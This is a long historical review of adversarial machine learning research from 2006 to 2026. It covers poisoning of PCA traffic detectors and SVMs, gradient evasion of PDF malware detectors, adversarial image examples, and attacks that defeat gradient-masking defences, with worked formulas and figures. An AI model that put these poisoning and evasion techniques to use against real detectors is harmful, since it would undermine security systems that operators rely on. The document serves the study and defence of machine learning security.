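In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied an attacker with more time. The target was a detector that looks for floods of traffic on backbone networks, the main lines that connect smaller networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. It learned four such directions from a week of traffic and raised an alarm when later traffic departed too far from them.

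PCA captures the largest variation in the data, so an attacker can influence it by adding variation. In this attack, someone who controls one hub of the network sends bursts of junk traffic along a route for a week. PCA then treats large swings on that route as normal, so the detector is more likely to miss a flood there the following week.

The team used recorded traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector missed 4% of floods without poisoning, about twice as many when the junk raised average traffic on the route by 4%, and 24% when it raised traffic by 10%. A patient attacker could do better by starting small and adding more junk each week. In this attack, which the team called Boiling Frog, traffic rose by only 5% a week, and after three weeks the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector.

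The defence in *Antidote* (2009), the fuller study that followed, replaces ordinary PCA with a version less affected by extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues had already found that giving the detector more than four directions did not help.

The researchers could easily count the emails, worm samples or extra traffic these attackers used. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, they didn't compare these amounts with what the attackers stood to gain. But the amounts at least measure things an operator could watch for on a real system.

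### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Earlier attackers had relied on insight into how particular learners worked, such as Polygraph's search for common strings. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead computed the most damaging training example in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which they presented at ICML.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If each example is a single number, with negative examples at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 3, the boundary lies halfway between the closest opposing examples, at 0. An attacker who adds an example labelled negative at −2 doesn't change the boundary, because −1 is still the closest negative example to the positive ones. Placing the added example at 0.8 instead moves the boundary to 0.9, so the model misclassifies positive inputs between 0 and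 0.9. Moving the added example to 0.9 would shift the boundary by another 0.05.

Real examples have hundreds of numbers and the classes overlap, so the attacker needs a systematic way to find the best position. Biggio and his co-authors described this as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which fits the boundary to all the training data, including the attack example x_c. The outer problem is the attacker's, who looks for the x_c that makes the trained model do worst on a separate set of examples:

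maximise over x_c: sum over k of max(0, 1 − y_k × f(x_k))

Here x_k is one of the separate examples, y_k is its label (1 or −1), and f is the score from the model trained with x_c included. If an example has label 1 and scores 2, it adds nothing to the sum. If it scores 0.3, it adds 0.7, and if it scores −1, it adds 2.

An evasion attack uses the gradient of a fixed model, but here changing x_c also changes the model, so the attacker needs to know how training would respond to a small change in x_c. Retraining the model once for each of 784 pixels would be slow, but the attacker can avoid this by using the mathematics of the SVM. Training gives every example a weight α. Examples well clear of the boundary get a weight of zero, those too close to it or on the wrong side get the maximum weight, and those exactly on the edge of the gap get weights in between.

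For an example on the edge, the label times the score must equal exactly 1. If x_c moves so little that no example changes group, this must still be true after retraining. The changes in the weights, dα, and in the model's constant term, db, must therefore satisfy

sum over j of Q_ij × dα_j + α_c × dQ_ic + y_i × db = 0, for each example i on the edge

sum over j of y_j × dα_j = 0

where j runs over the examples on the edge and Q_ij measures how similar examples i and j are, with a minus sign if their labels differ. There are as many linear equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve them and predict the new model without training it. Putting the result into the attacker's sum gives the gradient.

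The attack starts with a copy of an example from one class, labelled as the other. It moves the copy a small step along the gradient, updates the model, and repeats until the errors stop growing. The steps have to be small because the equations fail once an example changes group. If the copy starts too deep among examples that share its new label, it may get zero weight and stop affecting the model, like the example at −2.

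The researchers tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using models trained on 100 images each to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than mislabelling a random image did. The attack gradually made the image look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as, for example by straightening the lower part of a 7 until it resembled a 1. With only 100 training images, one image has a lot of influence, and results varied considerably between runs. The paper shows that the method finds very damaging examples, but not how much harm it would do to a model trained on thousands of images.

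Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker was unrealistic in three ways. The attacker knew the training data, which they justified as a worst case, adding that a real attacker could use similar data instead. The attacker also chose the label, whereas users of a spam filter label the mail. They also left open the problem, which Lowd and Meek had already noted, of writing a real email that produces the computed features. Handwritten digits avoid this problem because the pixels are the features. That made digits convenient for a paper about a method, but a result on digits is less informative about real attacks than the SpamBayes experiment.

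In 2022 the paper won ICML's Test of Time Award, which goes to the paper from ten years earlier with the most impact. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, which it said the community now studied widely. The University of Liechtenstein, Laskov's employer by then, reported that it came first among 244 papers. One of the two honourable mentions went to a well-known paper on large-scale unsupervised learning by Le, Ng and colleagues. The award is good evidence that poisoning mattered to machine learning researchers in 2022, after work on backdoors had drawn many of them to the subject, but it is weak evidence of how much they cared in 2012.

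### Workshops and a small circle of authors

Researchers working on these attacks soon had regular places to meet. The 2007 NIPS workshop on adversarial environments led to a special issue of *Machine Learning* in 2010. Laskov and Lippmann edited the issue, which included *The Security of Machine Learning*, a longer version of the Berkeley taxonomy with SpamBayes as its worked example. The next article, by Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, was about learning to classify with missing and corrupted features.

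AISec, the workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held its tenth meeting in 2017. Biggio and Roli consider it the most important of the events that show the field existed before 2014. They also list a workshop on machine learning methods for computer security at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long meetings of computer scientists, and date it to 2013.

The field also had its present name by then. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), expanded from an invited talk at AISec in 2010, described it as an "emerging field of study" concerned with effective machine learning against an adversarial opponent. The paper classifies attacks, models what the attacker can do, and discusses how the application limits the attacker.

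The field was small, however. Blaine Nelson co-wrote the 2006 taxonomy, the SpamBayes paper, both papers on network traffic, Huang's paper and the SVM paper. By the last two, he had moved from Berkeley to Tübingen, where Laskov also worked. Joseph and Tygar, both at Berkeley, co-wrote all of these except the SVM paper. Newsome, Karp and Song worked elsewhere, but much of the early work on poisoning came from one group and people who had passed through it.

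Most of this work did not appear at the leading security conferences either. The taxonomy came out at ASIACCS. *Paragraph* and the first paper on network traffic came out at RAID, a symposium on intrusion detection. The SpamBayes attack appeared at a USENIX workshop, and *Antidote* at a conference on internet measurement. Most of these venues were smaller or more specialised security meetings. NDSS, one of the four leading conferences, did publish the lower bounds on signature learners.

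Machine learning and data-mining conferences also published related work in these years. After the two KDD papers on spam, ICML published *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), in which Globerson and Roweis looked for classifiers that would still work if some input features disappeared. NIPS published Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), and in 2010 Kloft and Laskov presented an analysis of poisoned anomaly detectors at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. These papers come from the SVM paper's reference list, so they show that the main programmes accepted some such work, but not how common it was.

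The SVM paper followed Globerson and Roweis in testing on pairs of handwritten digits. Both papers appeared at ICML and used images before deep networks became the usual target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, traces the subject to cybersecurity papers from 2006 and 2008, but finds that the vast majority of the literature since then is about image classifiers.

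## The same attack found by two communities, 2013–2015

While working on poisoned support vector machines with Biggio and Nelson, Laskov also studied malicious PDF files. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013), presented at NDSS in February, described a detector that looks only at how a file is organised. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the detector themselves and concluded that a nonlinear model was almost impossible to evade. By December, two groups working independently had published ways to evade nonlinear models, one while studying malware detectors and the other while trying to find out what image-recognition networks learn.

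### A detector that seemed safe

A PDF file is a tree of objects, and each route through the tree gives a path of names. For example, a file that runs a script when someone opens it has the path /OpenAction/JS. Harmless files more often contain /Metadata, which malware authors tend to leave out to keep their files small. The detector checks which of 6,087 such paths a file contains. In a laboratory test on about 38,000 malicious and 90,000 harmless files, its best version missed 44 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones.

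The researchers then attacked the detector. They assumed an attacker who knew the whole model but could only add content, because deleting parts of a malicious file might stop it working. When the detector used a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the paths, adding one path was enough to get a real malicious file past it. A linear SVM sums weights, as the early spam filters did, so the attacker could add the paths with the most negative weights.

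They also tried an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF), which makes it nonlinear. This model stores some of the training files and compares each new file x with them:

score(x) = sum over i of α_i × y_i × exp(−γ × distance(x, x_i)²) − ρ

Here x_i is a stored file, y_i is 1 if that file is malicious and −1 if it is harmless, α_i is its weight, and ρ is a threshold. The exponential measures similarity, which is 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as they differ more. At γ = 0.0025, the value in the researchers' main tests, two files that differ in 100 paths have a similarity of 0.78, and two that differ in 1,000 have a similarity of 0.08. Adding a path changes all the similarities by amounts that depend on the other paths in the file, so the attacker has no fixed list of good paths to add.

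In the strongest attack they could think of, Šrndić and Laskov copied all the paths from the file the model rated most confidently as harmless into each of 5,000 malicious files. The linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50%, while the number of files the RBF model missed rose only from 28 to 30. The researchers had no mathematical explanation for the difference, but guessed that the nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered from the attacker. They also suggested that models that are easier to explain are easier to evade.

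Biggio and Roli say the guess about nonlinear models was wrong. Copying paths from a harmless file works well against a model that adds up weights. A nonlinear model that withstands this attack may still fail against one designed for nonlinear models.

### Following the gradient

Biggio and Roli recall reading the NDSS paper and asking what such an attack would look like. Their answer was to follow the gradient of the model's score, which an attacker can compute for nonlinear models too. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), whose co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov, developed this into a general method. Biggio and colleagues presented it at ECML PKDD in Prague that September. They credited the inspiration to a technique for analysing classifiers that Golland had presented at NIPS in 2002, so the attack had some roots in a machine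 learning conference from the start.

Let g(x) be the model's score, which is positive for malware and negative for harmless files. With only these two classes, the evasion attacker's problem is simply to

minimise g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

The attacker therefore makes the file look as harmless as possible within the limit, instead of stopping as soon as it gets through. Suppose a file scores 4, each added keyword lowers the score by 0.5, and the detector blocks anything that scores 0 or more. Nine keywords bring the score to −0.5 and the file gets through, but the designer can stop it by lowering the threshold to −1. An attacker who adds all 20 keywords the limit allows brings the score to −6. To catch that file, the designer would probably have to block many harmless ones.

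The method takes small steps along the gradient until the score stops falling, and brings the file back within the limit whenever a step goes past it. Against a linear model, it keeps adding the keyword with the most negative weight until the count reaches its maximum, then moves to the next keyword. Against an RBF model, the best keyword to add can change from step to step.

The attack could hardly start when a neural network gave a file a very high malicious score, because the gradient was close to zero. The last step of the network in this study converted a total t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The score changes with t at a rate of score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 when t is 0 but only about 0.00005 when t is 10. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a "mimicry" term, which rewards the attack for moving towards known harmless files.

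They first tried the method on handwritten digits, with a linear SVM trained on 100 images of 3s and 7s. The attack could change the pixels of a 3 by up to 5,000 grey levels in total. It produced an image that the model labelled 7 but that looked very little like a 7. With the mimicry term, the score fell more slowly and the image ended up as a mixture of the two digits.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half of them for training. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and the attacker could only raise the counts, by at most 50 in total. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. The attack got past the linear SVM almost every time with five to ten added keywords. It needed more added keywords to evade the RBF model, and with some settings the mimicry term made evasion much more likely.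 The neural network was hard to evade until the researchers added the mimicry term, so its apparent strength came mostly from its flat score.

In another version of the experiment, the attacker did not have the model itself, so they collected 100 files, sent them to the detector to get its labels, and trained a surrogate, a substitute model of the same type. Attacks computed on the surrogate worked on the real detector almost as often as attacks computed with full knowledge of it. This took far fewer queries than the hundreds of thousands of test emails that Lowd and Meek's algorithm needed, though the PDF attacker already knew the features and the type of model.

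These results are for altered keyword counts, not actual PDF files. Biggio and colleagues argued that turning the counts back into a file is easy, because the PDF format lets anyone append new objects. The detector also used different features from the one at NDSS, so the experiment did not directly overturn the earlier result. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. In 2013 Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto also evaded detectors of this kind, using real files and a different method (*Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*).

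### Invisible changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who worked at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and did not have malware or spam in mind. They released *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013 and presented it at ICLR in 2014. Other researchers had studied individual units by finding the images that activated a unit most strongly and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units gave sets of images that were just as easy to interpret, which cast doubt on the idea that single units have special meanings.

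They then looked at how a network behaves close to a picture that it classifies correctly. Most researchers assumed that a tiny change to the picture would leave the label alone. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected that changing the label would require visible changes to the object or the background. For a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

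minimise the L2 size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

where f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered picture and every pixel must stay within its normal range. This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network. They approximated it by minimising c × |r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low if the network confidently gives label l, and by searching for a suitable value of c.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that, for every network and picture tested, a change that was hard to see could make the network mislabel the picture. In the printed examples, AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Over 64 pictures, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. The paper called the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

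Random noise did far less damage than changes computed for a specific network. On handwritten digits, a computed change of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but about half were still classified correctly.

The researchers also tested whether images made to fool one network would fool others. They split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of units, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. The table gives the share of test images that B and C misclassified.

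| Test images | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 per pixel | 26% | 6% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 3% | 3% |

Szegedy and colleagues emphasised that images altered to fool one network also fool networks trained on entirely different data. The effect is real but weak for the smallest changes. Two networks trained on different data each misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images, and the smallest changes that fooled one raised the other's error rate by only about four percentage points. A change that barely fools one network often does not fool another with a slightly different decision boundary.

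The MNIST results also echo a 2005 finding by Lowd and Meek, whose spam filter became harder to evade when its weights were smaller. Limiting the size of the weights in a simple linear classifier raised the average change needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary test digits from 7% to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to train on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, this brought a small network's error rate on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The second was to limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. They calculated an upper bound on this magnification for every layer of AlexNet. The eight bounds multiply to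 about 790,000, which is far too large to rule out adversarial examples, but small bounds would guarantee a network against them.

### The smallest change or the most damaging one

Both papers use the classifier's score and the distance between the original and altered inputs. Szegedy and colleagues fix the wrong label they want and minimise the distance, while Biggio and colleagues limit the distance and push the score as far towards the wrong class as they can. The difference matters when someone uses the attack to compare the safety of two models.

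Suppose researchers test two models on the same ten pictures. Fooling the first model takes a change of size 5 for every picture. For the second, it takes a change of size 1 for five pictures and size 9 for the other five. The average smallest change is 5 in both cases, but the models fail in very different ways:

| Attacker's limit | Pictures that fool model 1 | Pictures that fool model 2 |
|---|---|---|
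| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

Biggio and Roli want researchers to report such a curve, with the error rate at each limit, and object that the smallest changes only describe an average. That is a fair criticism of Szegedy and colleagues, who reported an average. But if a minimum-distance attack finds the true smallest change for every picture, researchers can draw the whole curve by counting how many of those changes fall below each limit.

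The minimum-distance objective loses information about confidence. An input with the smallest possible change sits at the decision boundary, so a designer can catch it by moving the threshold slightly. It may also fail if the attacker worked from a surrogate, as the results for network C suggest. An attacker who doesn't know the exact model, or who expects the designer to react, should use the whole allowance. The minimum-distance objective is better for studying how sensitive a fixed, fully known model is, which is what Szegedy's group wanted to know. Biggio and Roli make the same distinction and call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed.

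However, the early security papers also treated evasion as a minimisation problem. Lowd and Meek's "minimal adversarial cost" of 2005 is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. If the cost is the L2 size of the change, finding this minimum is nearly the same problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed. In this respect, the deep learning paper was closer to the work on spam than the 2013 malware paper was.

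### Many small changes in the same direction

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which are found everywhere among the other numbers but would almost never be picked at random. A year later, two of the same researchers, Goodfellow and Szegedy, offered a simpler explanation with Shlens. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014, published at ICLR 2015), they argued that networks misclassify these examples because they behave too much like linear models.

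Consider a linear model of a colour picture with 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or eight steps of brightness. The attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one. Each change then adds about 0.0003 to the score, and together they add

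3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The shift is zero on average, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The same amount of change per pixel therefore moves the score about 55 times as far when it follows the weights as when it is random. With four times as many inputs and weights of the same size, the shift from following the weights would quadruple, while the shift from random noise would only double. This explains why large images are vulnerable and why random noise does so little. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far the right class was ahead.

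Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the gradient at a picture should then predict the score well for some distance around it, so that one step is enough:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The loss measures how wrong the network is about the correct label. If its gradient for three pixels is 0.3, −0.01 and 0.002, the attack changes them by +ε, −ε and +ε. It uses only the sign of each entry because an L-infinity limit allows every pixel to change by the full ε. The researchers called this attack the fast gradient sign method. It requires only one gradient for each picture, whereas the 2013 method solved an optimisation problem for each one.

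The limit on the change determines what the attack looks like. The PDF attacker had a limit on the total number of added keywords, so it added only the most useful one. An attacker with an L-infinity limit changes every input a little. The limit also affects which defences work. Biggio and Roli mention that before 2010 researchers tried to protect spam filters by spreading weight evenly over many words. If a model has weights 4, 0, 0 and 0, changing one input by 1 can move the score by 4, but with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 it moves the score by only 1. An attacker who can change all four inputs by 1 moves the score by 4 in both cases, so this defence does nothing against the sign attack.

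On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the sign attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that the digits are essentially black or white and people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the error rate was 87%. They also showed that an invisible change of 0.007 made a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, misclassify a picture.

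Because the attack took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They trained on the average of the loss on the ordinary picture and the loss on the altered one, and computed new alterations as the network changed. They noted that this method, adversarial training, can be seen as minimising the worst-case error, an idea that other researchers later turned into the standard min-max objective. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas adding random noise of the same size during training left it at 86% to 90%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, which they presented as a main benefit of the method.

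The 17.9% error rate needs the same caution as the 2 extra misses out of 5,000 in the NDSS paper. It was measured with the same one-step attack that generated the training examples, so it gives little information about how the network would do against an attack with many steps.

The linear explanation also accounts for images that fool several models. If separate networks learn roughly the same weights for the same task, a change that follows one network's weights will roughly follow the others'. In one test, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 85% of the time. The deep network and an RBF network agreed only 54% of the time, so linearity probably explains a good part of the effect but not all of it.

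Goodfellow and colleagues considered RBF networks resistant, much as Šrndić and Laskov had considered their RBF detector, but Goodfellow's group meant that the networks had low confidence when they were wrong. With ε = 0.25, an RBF network still misclassified 55% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. It was also a poor classifier in general, and the researchers couldn't train deeper versions well.

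### Who found it first

Besides calling 2014 the wrong start date, Biggio and Roli complain that newcomers kept rediscovering earlier work. Their examples include attacking through a surrogate model, which researchers later used to defeat the distillation defence for deep networks, and taking repeated gradient steps within a limit. They also point to maximum-confidence attacks, which Carlini and Wagner used to break several later defences, and to papers that presented evasion of malware detectors as a new threat. They consider adversarial training similar to the way Dalvi and colleagues retrained their spam filter on simulated attacks in 2004. In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues had also suggested adding attack samples to the training set, but they did not test it.

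The dates support Biggio and Roli on the main point, since the Prague paper described gradient attacks on neural networks three months before Szegedy and colleagues released their paper. Biggio and Roli describe the two discoveries as parallel, with different starting points, and cite a talk in which Goodfellow gave the same account.

They write that the 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear models, but the paper describes the model in its digit experiment as a linear SVM. The nonlinear models it attacked were PDF detectors, and its neural networks had a single hidden layer and about 100 inputs.

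The deep learning papers added several new results. Szegedy and colleagues attacked some of the best image classifiers available and succeeded on every picture, with changes that people could hardly see. Biggio and colleagues had not tried to hide their changes from a human viewer. Their surrogate was also always the same type of model as the target, whereas Szegedy's group showed that images made to fool one network could also fool networks with a different design. Goodfellow and colleagues added a testable explanation of the attacks and a method fast enough to use on every training image.

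Spammers and malware writers had been evading filters for years, so a new way past a PDF detector was bad news but not surprising. The image result was surprising because networks that classified new photographs well failed on copies that looked identical, which contradicted what many researchers believed the networks had learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared these models to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it.

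The distance meant different things in the two lines of work. Biggio and colleagues wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort or what the attacker lost by making the changes. For example, it could be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. In the deep learning papers, it stood for whether a person would notice the change. Neither of those papers specified who would want to alter a photograph or what they would gain. Szegedy and colleagues cited 13 works and Goodfellow and colleagues about 20, and none of those works came from the research on attacks against spam filters and malware detectors.

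## How the papers moved to deep learning conferences, 2014–2026

Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues presented both of their papers at ICLR, which first met in 2013. Other researchers then wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples. Several people have counted these papers, but their counts mostly show how fast the subject grew, so the move between conferences needs separate evidence.

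### How many papers

For his talk in May 2018, Evans counted the papers on "adversarial examples" that Google Scholar found for each year since 2013. From those it had found by 22 May, he projected 1,241.5 papers for all of 2018, which implies about 483 in the first 142 days. His chart also shows the number 675 without a year. This is probably the count for 2017 rather than the running count for 2018, because 675 papers by 22 May would have given a projection of about 1,735.

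*Lessons from the Last 3000 Years of Adversarial Examples* (Evans, 2018) had shown an earlier version of the chart, with results up to 13 May, in which the number was 654. If both numbers are for 2017, Google Scholar found another 21 papers from that year in nine days of May 2018, so its counts for recent years are probably too low. That may partly explain why a later version, which Evans used in lectures (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2019), projected 1,827 papers for 2018. It projected 2,902 for 2019.

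A search for a phrase also finds papers that mention it only in passing, and it misses malware research that uses the term "evasion" instead. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and then worked at Google, kept a list of papers on the subject itself. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), he put the total at over 1,000, growing by more than one a day. Evans projected more than twice that many for 2019 alone, so a figure for the size of this literature is hard to interpret without knowing which papers it counts.

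Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. It covers papers on arXiv, a free online archive where most machine learning papers appear before a conference publishes them. By 1 September 2026 the continuation had 2,806 entries, about eight a day since 15 September 2025.

A classifier picks the new entries. Waseda University trained it on Carlini's list, using logistic regression on word counts that give more weight to rarer words. Logistic regression is another name for maximum entropy, the method in Lowd and Meek's spam filter. The classifier scores each new paper from 0% to 100%, and the list shows those that score 40% or more. On papers held out of training, its AUC was 0.998, which means that a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't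 99.8% of the time.

That figure doesn't show how many of the 2,806 entries are mistakes. If the classifier scored 100,000 papers on other subjects and gave 0.5% of them a score of 40% or more, the list would contain 500 papers that don't belong there. Some of the entries for August 2026 look like mistakes. Judging by its title, one with a score of 73% is about using machine learning to detect attacks on web applications.

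Other entries cover poisoning or prompts that make a language model break its rules, so the list includes much more than altered photographs. Part of its growth since 2019 comes from new kinds of targets.

### Where the papers appeared

The Waseda list gives titles and authors but not conferences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) includes figures on venues, which Zhang collected to show that researchers publish more attacks than defences. Zhang started from 16 review papers on AI security and privacy, all from leading security conferences or IEEE SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The reviews cited 644 different papers that mainly present an attack and 518 that mainly present a defence.

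| Where the cited papers appeared | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI venues | 332 | 297 |
| Security venues | 189 | 90 |

The remaining papers were preprints or appeared elsewhere. AI venues published more than twice as many of the cited papers as security venues did, even though the reviewers were writing for security conferences and probably knew the security literature best. A similar count from reviews at machine learning conferences would probably give AI venues a larger share.

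The shift was stronger for defences than for attacks. Among the cited papers published at AI or security venues, 64% of attack papers and 77% of defence papers appeared at AI venues. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers at each of the four leading security conferences, by ratios ranging from 1.95 to 1 at CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. This fits the machine learning community's emphasis on performance, because a defence is usually a new training method that scores better on a shared benchmark.

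Zhang's AI venues include computer vision conferences as well as deep learning conferences. The computer vision conferences published many of the attacks, and at CVPR, the largest of these conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by 4.64 to 1. The reviews also cover privacy, language models and model theft, so the table counts more than papers on adversarial examples.

Zhang's other chart, of papers by year, shows few attacks or defences until about 2015 and rapid growth afterwards. The numbers fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the time it takes to write and publish a review. The venue figures combine all years, so they can't show when AI venues overtook security venues. Citations also favour well-known papers, so Zhang's ratios may not hold for papers that nobody cites. A better test would be to count the relevant titles in each conference's proceedings every year and divide by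 the number of papers it accepted.

### Researchers in both communities

Carlini, a security researcher, came to publish at both security venues and deep learning conferences. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Nicholas Carlini*, begins in 2012 with papers on voting machines and browser extensions. His first paper at a deep learning conference came in 2018, and ML Anthology's list of his work at machine learning venues, *Carlini, Nicholas*, also starts with that paper. The table counts his papers in the main programmes, as listed on dblp in August 2025.

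| Years | Four leading security conferences | ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | 5 | 0 |
| 2018–August 2025 | 13 | 36 |

These papers include work on privacy and on ordinary machine learning, so they aren't a count of his papers on adversarial examples. But they show that he published at security conferences more often after 2018 than before, even though most of his work appeared at machine learning conferences.

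His best-known early paper on the subject, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. He wrote it with David Wagner, his co-author at Berkeley on much of his earlier security work. It attacked image classifiers with the kind of problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed at ICLR, and improved the method for solving it. As Evans sets it out, the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the altered picture x′ that makes

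distance(x, x′) + c × g(x′)

as small as possible, where

g(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of class t, −κ)

Suppose the attacker wants the label "dog", and the network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3. Then g is 2, and the attack lowers it by raising the score for "dog" or lowering the score for "cat". If κ is 0, g stops falling once the two scores are equal. If κ is 4, the attack continues until the score for "dog" is 4 higher, which makes the altered picture more likely to fool another network too. The attack uses the scores from just before the network turns them into probabilities, which avoids the flat gradients that had stopped Biggio and colleagues' attack on a confident neural network in 2013.

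Nicolas Papernot also came from security, as a doctoral student of Patrick McDaniel at Penn State. He and McDaniel worked with Goodfellow on a black-box attack that fooled image classifiers run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They trained a surrogate model on the services' outputs, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with a PDF detector. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post for a general computer science audience, covered this attack and a recent OpenAI article on adversarial examples. *Awesome Adversarial Machine Learning*, a collection of links, lists Papernot first among the OpenAI article's six authors and Goodfellow second.

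Deep learning researchers also presented at security venues. The first workshop on deep learning and security, where Evans gave his talk, was held with the IEEE symposium in 2018. Evans quoted a definition of adversarial examples that Goodfellow had given there earlier that day. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) summarises a keynote on the state of defences from the same workshop.

The early researchers stayed active too. Biggio and Carlini co-chaired AISec in 2019, and in 2022 Biggio and Roli published a NeurIPS paper with Carlini on how to tell when an attack has failed for technical reasons. That year, Biggio, Laskov and Carlini also helped write the report of another Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning security. By then the early work had received some of the credit it was owed. Carlini (2018), a reading list for newcomers, starts with the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues.

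### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

The best-known exchange between the two communities began when ICLR accepted about a dozen papers on defences for its 2018 meeting. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the nine defences that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. They attacked each defence within the limits its designers had set for the attacker, and broke six completely and one partly.

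All seven defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients and described three ways it happens.

A defence can break the gradient by encoding the input in sudden steps. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack over many iterations.

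A defence can also make the gradient random. One ICLR paper proposed resizing each picture by a random amount and adding a random border before classifying it. An attacker can average the gradients from several random draws instead of trying every choice, although the paper had said that attacking a larger set of random choices would be "computationally impossible". If three draws give a pixel gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.1, so the attacker should raise the pixel, whereas an attacker using only the second draw would lower it.

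Finally, a defence can make the computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing on the way back. PixelDefend, for example, uses a second network to move each picture, over many steps, towards more typical pictures before classification. Since the cleaned picture is almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture and applied it to the original.

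| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under its designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
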